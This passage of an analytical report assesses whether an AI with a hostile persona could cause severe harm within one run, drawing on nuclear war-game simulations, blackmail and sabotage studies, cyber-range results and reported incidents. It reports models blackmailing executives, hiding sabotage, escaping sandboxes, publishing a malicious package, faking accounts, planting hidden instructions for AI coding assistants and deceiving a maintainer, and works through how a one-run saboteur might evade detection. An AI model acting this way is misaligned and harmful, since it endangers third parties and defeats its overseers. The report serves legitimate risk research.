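Gemini began that session with almost no history. It learned of its own earlier objections by reading old messages in the workspace, and then acted on them. This is fairly similar to the case of the software company, where a strange document sets off the agent, although Gemini was defending a principle and wasn't trying to do as much harm as possible.

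Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted their scenarios to produce them, so none of these rates can be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers also warn that a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of a scenario that would make that model fail.

### Twenty-one nuclear games

A nuclear launch order is the extreme case of harm that depends on authority. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne simulated longer crises with newer models. Over 21 games totaling 329 turns, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

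In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. The software reminded each model of earlier turns, much as an agent continues from its own notes. A whole game therefore fits within one episode as defined here.

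At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. That is 20 of the 21, and the exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. The following figures are shares of the games each model played:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached full nuclear war |
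|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases, and a model deliberately chose full nuclear war in just one of them. That was Gemini, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 got there twice because of a rule that simulated accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something more severe. It had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. (A few of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose full war, but the main text is clear that it didn't.)

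Some games escalated more gradually than Gemini's. In one, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and sometimes threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini came to expect bluffs. On turn 19, facing defeat at turn 20, GPT-5.2 launched the nuclear campaign that the accident rule then turned into full war. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

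The final decision was a single choice, but some buildup came before it. The three cases of full nuclear war came on turns 4, 5 and 19. Even the longest buildup fits inside one episode, and a hostile persona that already had the authority could skip it, as Gemini nearly did.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. This suggests that deadlines had a large effect, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two. A hostile persona that lasts for one run also has a deadline, and a model that recognized this might likewise take a drastic step near the end.

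The game's scoring also favored aggression. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. No humans played for comparison, so we can't conclude from the 95% figure that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. But Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's percentages are rough estimates, since they come from 21 games and from models that newer ones have since replaced.

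### Whether the models thought it was real

A model that reads about "President Alpha" and "Premier Beta" has good reason to think it is playing a game, and using the biggest weapon may be a sensible way to win a war game. A model could also take the executive in the server room for a character in a thriller. If the models thought these people were fictional, their choices may be weak evidence of how they would treat real people.

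A related worry is that the Cold War setting steered the models. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. But all three could still have believed they were playing a game, since people also play the same game in different styles.

Anthropic's 2025 study has more direct evidence on whether disbelief makes models misbehave. In a version of the blackmail scenario, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is the opposite of what we would expect if disbelief caused the misbehavior. Still, the two groups depend on the model's own conclusions, and whatever inclined it toward blackmail may also have inclined it to call the situation real. There was little difference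 in the newer sabotage scenario, where Gemini hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the other 8.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, while one that thinks it is playing a game may do anything because it thinks nobody will get hurt. These figures concern suspicion of a test, but the objection to Payne's results is about models believing they are in a game.

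Even if the objection is correct, a persona shift could lead a model to treat a real control room as the setting of a story, and a valve there would still open if the model thought the people next to it weren't real. Claude Mythos 5 has already made a similar mistake, taking the real internet for a simulation. The objection is a good reason to expect fewer such choices in real jobs, where most of the input is tedious and isn't written to lead up to a crisis, but it doesn't reduce the damage such a choice would do.

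### Whether anyone would carry out the order

The models in Payne's war games did not control real weapons. Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," but expects AI to play a growing part in related tasks, such as selecting targets and judging how a crisis might escalate. Payne also notes that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support.

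Governments keep the details of their launch procedures secret, so outsiders depend heavily on what leaders say about them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the White House said this in a written statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand that control to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

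Broader promises have been harder to get. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul adopted a nonbinding declaration calling for human control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons, but China didn't sign it, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. At the next such summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China refused, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

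President Trump and Xi discussed the use of AI in military decisions in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in such decisions. In the interview, he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions," which would leave out many smaller strikes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

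Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The two governments described it more vaguely. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control." According to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) on TechRadar, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. By contrast, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that after their September summit in Washington, both governments had issued written statements announcing a channel for AI-related incidents.

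The lack of a text matters because the two sides may mean different things by human control. Breaking Defense reported that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can oversee it or shut it off once it is running. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would not count as autonomous under that definition.

A launch system that doesn't accept orders from software would stop a hostile run. The presidents' 2024 statement can't itself block a command, but it is reasonable evidence that both countries intend to keep their nuclear launch systems that way. On that evidence, a model probably can't start a nuclear war by issuing an order. There is much less public evidence about conventional weapons.

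### Advice to the person who decides

A model without authority might still influence someone who has it. Suppose an official with a few minutes to respond to a possible attack asks an AI system to summarize the incoming reports, and the system turns hostile and reports an attack that isn't happening. The official still makes the decision, so a human is formally in control. The 2024 commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not what the decision-maker reads beforehand.

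Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes rising concern that interaction between humans and AI might add risk to decisions in a crisis. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that American and Chinese experts discuss the use of AI in nuclear operations directly with each other, instead of leaving the subject to their leaders.

An official with an hour and several other sources would be exercising real judgment, so the model's bad advice would count as "start only." If the official had only two minutes and a single screen, they might do little more than pass the model's conclusion along, which is closer to "act finished."

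Targeting in Gaza may be an example of the second situation. In April 2024, citing six intelligence officers, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. No one has reported that Lavender was a language model or suggested that it turned hostile.

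If the report is accurate, though, it suggests how fast a hostile adviser could work. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each recommendation could approve 1,080 in six hours. If one in twenty of these were deliberately false and each resulting strike killed one person, 54 people would die, slightly more than California's threshold. This is an upper limit for a single reviewer, since no officer works that steadily and no air force strikes that quickly. It also assumes that nobody notices the pattern during the strikes.

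People sometimes overrule automated warnings. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the attack, so he correctly reported a false alarm. A hostile model could invent a more believable attack, but it couldn't fake confirmation from the radar unless someone had also given it control over what the radar operators saw.

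## Attacking a simulated company network in one run

A model without control over the radar screens could try to break into them, but a break-in takes many steps, each depending on the ones before. In its argument, Anthropic assumes that severe harm takes more steps than a model can complete in one run. The best public evidence on how many steps fit into a run comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and has models attack them without human help.

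### Thirty-two steps

AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four separate sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control of the network. The Decoder explains that the model can reach the network at the start but has no passwords, and must work its way to a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

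In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs in its first test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, did better than any earlier model and also beat Claude Mythos 5.

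The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower," in 3 of 10 runs. That range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about how well it could attack machinery.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Nobody was defending The Last Ones, the network lacked common security tools, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. AISI had also told the models to attack, so these results aren't evidence of how often a model would choose to attack.

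### The arithmetic of a long chain

If each step in a 32-step chain succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ends the run, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*^32. That is about 72% at 99% per step, but only 19% at 95%. On this formula, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of runs that finish, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

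Real runs don't follow the formula closely. If Opus 4.6 had the same chance of success at every step, its average of 16 steps would imply about 95.3% per step, and it should have finished about one run in five. It finished none of its ten. This could be bad luck, since a model with those odds would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time, but some steps are probably much harder than others. GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from a stall like this whether the model lacked the hacking skill for one step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

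The formula also allows only one attempt at each step, while an agent that gets a command wrong can usually try another. If it has *r* independent attempts, its chance of passing a step rises to

1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*

and its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises much more:

| Success per attempt | One attempt per step | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
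| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |

An agent that fails 20% of its attempts at each step would almost never finish the chain without retries, but with three attempts per step it would finish about 75% of the time.

But repeated attempts are not independent. An error message may show the agent what went wrong and improve its next attempt, or the agent may lack knowledge it needs and fail every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on whole tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would have helped only with the mixed group.

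Retries also help only if a failed attempt doesn't alert a defender who locks the agent out. An agent that succeeds on 95% of attempts at each step, and can try each step twice, has a 92% chance of finishing all 32 steps. If a single failure at any of four closely watched steps ends the run, that chance falls to 76%. If a single failure at any step ends the run, it falls back to 19%.

Even a successful step can set off an alert. If defenders had a 2% chance of noticing each step, an agent that never failed would reach the end unnoticed only 52% of the time. Alerts had no consequences on The Last Ones, so a model could keep trying until it ran out of tokens.

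### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both OpenAI models took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier leader on The Last Ones, failed every time.

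GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes despite its twelve successes in a row, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. But nobody had given these models a path to follow. They got through by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the British agency that reviewed the range's design, warned that the progress of such models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

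The test was still easier than a real attack, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a small network has less to search but also fewer ways in. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold.

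AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Those safeguards are meant mainly to stop human attackers, but a filter that blocks hacking would also hinder a hostile persona.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling," because more money, better software around the model or human guidance might improve it. That seems fair for the technical side of a break-in, but it doesn't apply to staying hidden, which Zero Energy didn't test.

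Zero Energy weakens another of Anthropic's premises. A saboteur limited to one run seemed to need luck because it would have only the access that run happened to give it. If an agent that starts with a minor foothold can take control of a network within the run, many more jobs could give it a dangerous opportunity. But the damage it could then do would depend on what the network runs, and most companies have nothing on their computers that could kill 50 people.

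### When somebody defends the network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents defending networks against AI attackers. Attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders, depending on the test, and 0% to 55% of the time with them. Claude Opus 4.6 was by far the best model overall. As a defender in a simulated military intelligence network, it kept the attacker from taking over any of the 15 computers. In a simulated company network, it only slowed the attack, tripling the time to compromise and cutting the number of compromised computers by 45%.

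Such a delay hinders a hostile persona that lasts for one run more than it hinders a criminal who can come back tomorrow. For example, tripling a three-hour attack to nine hours would make it too long to finish in a six-hour run.

The defending agents made some of the same security mistakes as human teams, and the outcome depended heavily on how well they could monitor the network. The attackers were also well behind today's best models. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. But finding new flaws is a different skill from staying hidden, and if models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in, a company with alert defenders would be much safer than Zero Energy's results suggest.

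### How long a task a model can complete

Cyber ranges cover one kind of work. METR uses a more general measure, a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs the model six times on each task. It fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50% success.

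METR put the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours," with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR added this estimate in May 2026 and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, up from 14. In March, METR (2026) noted that no task took more than 30 hours, and that its horizon estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction and very sensitive to the choice of a logistic curve.

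AISI has the same problem with its own cyber tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. More capable models have come out since, so these tests no longer give a useful upper limit on how much a model can do in one run.

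A horizon is easy to mistake for such a limit. The simplest way to extend it to longer tasks is to assume that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is its time horizon. This is the 32-step formula again, with hours in place of steps. A task as long as the horizon succeeds half the time, and one twice as long succeeds a quarter of the time. With a horizon of 16 hours, a model would complete a 64-hour task, more than a week and a half of full-time human work, about 6% of the time. A company couldn't sell a product that worked so rarely, but 6% is a high chance of success for a very harmful act.

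The same formula also gives the longest task that an AI could complete with a given chance of success. For an 80% chance, that is about a third of the horizon, or roughly five hours in this example. For a 99% chance, it is only about 14 minutes. A saboteur that gets one opportunity might therefore do better to choose a short task.

For a 20-hour task like The Last Ones, a 16-hour horizon implies a success rate of 42%, with a range of 20% to 78% based on METR's confidence interval. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% and 60% of attempts. Both results fall within the range, but this is only mildly reassuring because the range is wide enough to include most possible results. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

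### Clock time and subagents

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At three times human speed, a hypothetical figure, an agent would do 18 hours of human work in six hours, nearly as much as The Last Ones requires.

Harder problems can still take a long time. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A saboteur with only six hours would usually, but not always, run out of time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

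An episode includes every subagent it starts, so subagents can fit more work into the same hours. OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra use up to 64 of them to look for flaws in a web browser, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Sixty-four subagents running for six hours would work 384 hours in total. At three times human speed, that would be 1,152 hours of human work, more than half a working year.

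That total counts only if the work can be divided. METR doesn't regard a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them all in an hour. Subagents are good at work that can be split up like this, such as searching a large program for flaws. They help much less when each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a job would take one agent 64 hours, and 10 of those hours are steps that must happen in order. Even if 64 subagents split the other 54 hours perfectly, the job would take almost 11 hours. In OpenAI's browser test, the first success took 29 hours, and the version of the browser used turned out to lack some of its usual protections.

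Subagents can also all attempt the same thing. If each of ten has a 30% chance of success and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. But ten simultaneous attacks on a network are easier to notice than one, and a defender who spots the most obvious one may block the other nine.

### What still takes more than one run

Several models have completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in a single run. The attack would take an expert about two and a half working days, so a plan with many steps doesn't need many episodes. "Sustained effort" therefore no longer implies many runs, though that was a reasonable reading when Anthropic published its pilot report in 2025.

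However, the hostile persona would have to last that long. AISI's instructions kept its models attacking for the whole run, but a persona that arose partway through might fade, especially if the model had to continue from a summary several times.

Waiting can also spread a plan over several runs. An agent can work faster than a person, but it still has to wait for a manager who approves releases on Thursdays or a server that restarts once a month. A harmful plan that depends on several such events may take longer than any normal run, even if the agent's own part takes only minutes. Companies can add such waits deliberately. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is longer than GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, though an agent left working for three days could wait it out.

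## Claude Mythos 5 on the open internet: a malicious package and a refused code change

In the summer of 2026, two tests of AI hacking skill led to attacks on real people and companies. In both, Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most serious attack within a single run. It was trying to finish a capture-the-flag challenge (breaking into a practice computer to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag"), not playing a saboteur. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior," presumably after the spirit that grants a wish without caring what the wisher would have wanted. The two cases are poor evidence of how often a model would turn hostile. But unlike in the cyber ranges, the model acted against websites, companies and people who had no part in any test.

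### The malicious package

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first case on July 30. Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercise, had left the internet open. To reach its fictional target, the model's plan was to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the target to install it.

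In September, Anthropic (2026) published a longer analysis with a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 70. It then spent more than 1,300 actions trying to open an account and upload the package, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. It published the package around action 1,400.

PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the firm's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

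Anthropic found four such incidents. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, each with a single instance of the model. If the actions in the PyPI run were evenly spaced, the model published its package between 7 and 25 hours after it started, so a saboteur with only six hours would have run out of time. But most of the delay came from not having an account, which an agent whose job is to publish its company's packages already has.

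PyPI removed the package quickly, but no one traced it to the model. Anthropic learned of the attack only on July 24, a day after it began reviewing 141,006 test runs. It started the review because OpenAI had disclosed a breach by its own models. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27, and the ones it could reach had noticed nothing. This weakens the premise that people will notice an attack. An automated system detected the package within an hour, but no one reported the database intrusion until Anthropic read its own records.

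### Three other incidents

The other incidents Anthropic found also began with a model that couldn't reach its flag. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. It broke in and copied user data, and in the most aggressive run it also deleted a user's account. The model described the company as real in its reasoning but assumed it was part of the exercise.

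An internal research model was targeting a practice machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's systems. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit the task. The command for quitting didn't work, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

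Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The seven runs can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehavior, though, because most of the transcripts searched showed no sign of internet access, and the model had no chance to do the same thing in them.

### What the model made of the evidence

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models' reasoning had repeatedly contained statements that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic took those statements at face value. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm.

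Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, which it was. It wrote that publishing the package would in that case be an attack and "NOT okay." It then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment.

To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed the model's outputs from the run, one at a time, to fresh instances of Mythos 5. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said the system was real in only about 1% of its actions.

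Anthropic also used resampling, which meant restarting the model from chosen points in the run with altered text to see whether its actions would change. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replies that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which the model went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Attempts to upload the package by the original route fell to zero only when Anthropic told the model outright that the machine it had contacted was on the public internet. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of cases.

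These results bear on the objection that models misbehave in tests because they think nothing is real. Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, but making it doubt this changed what it said much more than what it did, so the stated belief may have been more an excuse for its actions than their cause. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak evidence for the same interpretation, which the company considers inconclusive. METR is conducting an independent investigation.

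Proof that the company was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, which already believed it was. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced how often the model continued from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. An explicit prohibition in its instructions stopped it entirely. A hostile persona would have no reason to respect the notice or the prohibition, so these findings are reassuring only about agents that overstep while trying to do their jobs.

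### How long a harmful course of action lasts

Experiments on personas had left open whether a harmful aim would last through hours of agent work. Mythos 5 pursued its aim for more than 1,800 actions, even though it twice had to continue from a summary. After the first summary, it almost stopped acknowledging that its actions might affect real people. After the second, it acknowledged this in roughly a third of its answers to researchers' questions but kept preparing the next package.

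Anthropic found what it called a "momentum effect." The model stopped 90% of the time when researchers inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. This is better evidence than the chat experiments that an agent's own output can keep it on a harmful course. However, the instructions still told the model to find the flag, and a spontaneous persona would not have that support for its aim.

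A run might also stop by itself, as the internal research model's did. But when Anthropic replayed the moment at which that model recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 50% chance of stopping within 120 actions and a 90% chance within 400. If the chances aren't independent, and some runs never stop, waiting longer would help much less. Anthropic was unsure which case is closer to the truth.

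Instructions that let the internal model end an impossible exercise without penalty worked far better. With them, it always ended the exercise within four turns of losing its target. This is an easy precaution against agents that persist too long, but it wouldn't stop one that was trying to cause damage.

### Whether newer models would do it again

Anthropic tested eight models in simulated versions of these situations. In one, a capture-the-flag task had no solution within the permitted scope, and researchers counted severely harmful acts such as faking an identity or planting malicious code. In another, the model worked on ordinary technical tasks, including software engineering, but couldn't complete them without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it.

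| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox during technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models in the table, did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests. In the capture-the-flag task, they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so the improvement is mainly a recovery from Mythos 5's unusually bad result. The sandbox results show clearer progress and are more relevant to an agent at a software company, which nobody has asked to hack anything. Anthropic thinks the misbehavior in the incidents is unlikely in ordinary use because users aren't asking for hacking,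 but Mythos 5 tried to cross a boundary in more than half of the ordinary jobs in the sandbox test.

None of these figures shows how often such behavior occurs in real use. The tests relied on another AI that actively tried to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often models doing real work face an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful act, the model also treated its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake, and this time it was right. Anthropic doesn't think the tests can rank its models precisely.

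Anthropic found no single cause of the bias, but it suspects that training mostly in simulations makes a model more likely to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. It had also trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another version without them. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it, but now calls leaving them out a mistake.

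### The refused code change

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, describes the other test, in which the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. The test compared seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

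Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Those rates are high for actions that nobody requested, but the conditions encouraged such actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that AISI hadn't told the models to avoid the internet. In some runs, AISI had also mistakenly given the agents instructions for the easier range, which prohibited the intended way into the harder one. The wrong instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents overstepped even when their instructions allowed them to solve the task properly.

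According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. A coincidence in Mythos 5's search results led it to two developers who had no connection with the test. It wrongly concluded that the practice network would download one of their projects, and that it could get into the network by adding malicious code to that project. Anyone could propose a change to the public project, but a maintainer had to approve the change before it reached users.

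The model submitted malicious code hidden in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It invented several people to pressure the maintainers, wrote to the maintainers directly, and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw that the change contained malware and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir in public, and used a second false account to defend the first. Demir didn't know that both accounts belonged to an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion because two apparent strangers were contradicting him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, assessed it with Claude's help, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer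 closed the request.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general monitoring alerted its security team to data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, so it had gone on for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

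In Anthropic's four incidents, the models never tried to hide what they had done. In AISI's test, Mythos 5, one of those models, rewrote the record of its changes and falsely presented the malware as an accident to get the code approved. Nobody had instructed it to deceive. The model can already cover up its actions for the sake of an exercise, so a hostile persona would not need to supply that ability.

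AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on October 23. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that Mythos 5 kept attacking after being told that its targets were real, and that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment." In Anthropic's earlier experiments, plainly telling the model that its targets were real had mostly stopped it. But in those experiments the model was told before it had done anything harmful, so momentum from the attack already under way may explain the difference. Constantin also reports that newer models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed it.

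### A scanner and a maintainer

Gooding points out that automated scanners installed the PyPI package before any person had looked at it, while in the other attack the agent had to get past a human reviewer and failed.

Publishing the package completed the act, because machines then routinely installed it. The intrusion into the security firm's database also caused some of the harm within the run. The code change was "start only," however much work the agent put into it, because it would not reach the project's users unless the maintainer accepted it.

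The division between machines and people wasn't absolute. In another of AISI's runs, an automated GitHub service that processes software packages ran the agent's code in at least 53 of its containers (isolated environments that each run a program). Nobody reviewed the code first, but the isolation protected GitHub, and AISI found no sign that the agent had compromised GitHub's systems.

A human reviewer also slows an attack down. Volunteers may take days to look at a proposed change. A six-hour run would be over by then, and the model couldn't answer their questions or invent a second reviewer. Mythos 5 could argue with Demir only because its run was still going.

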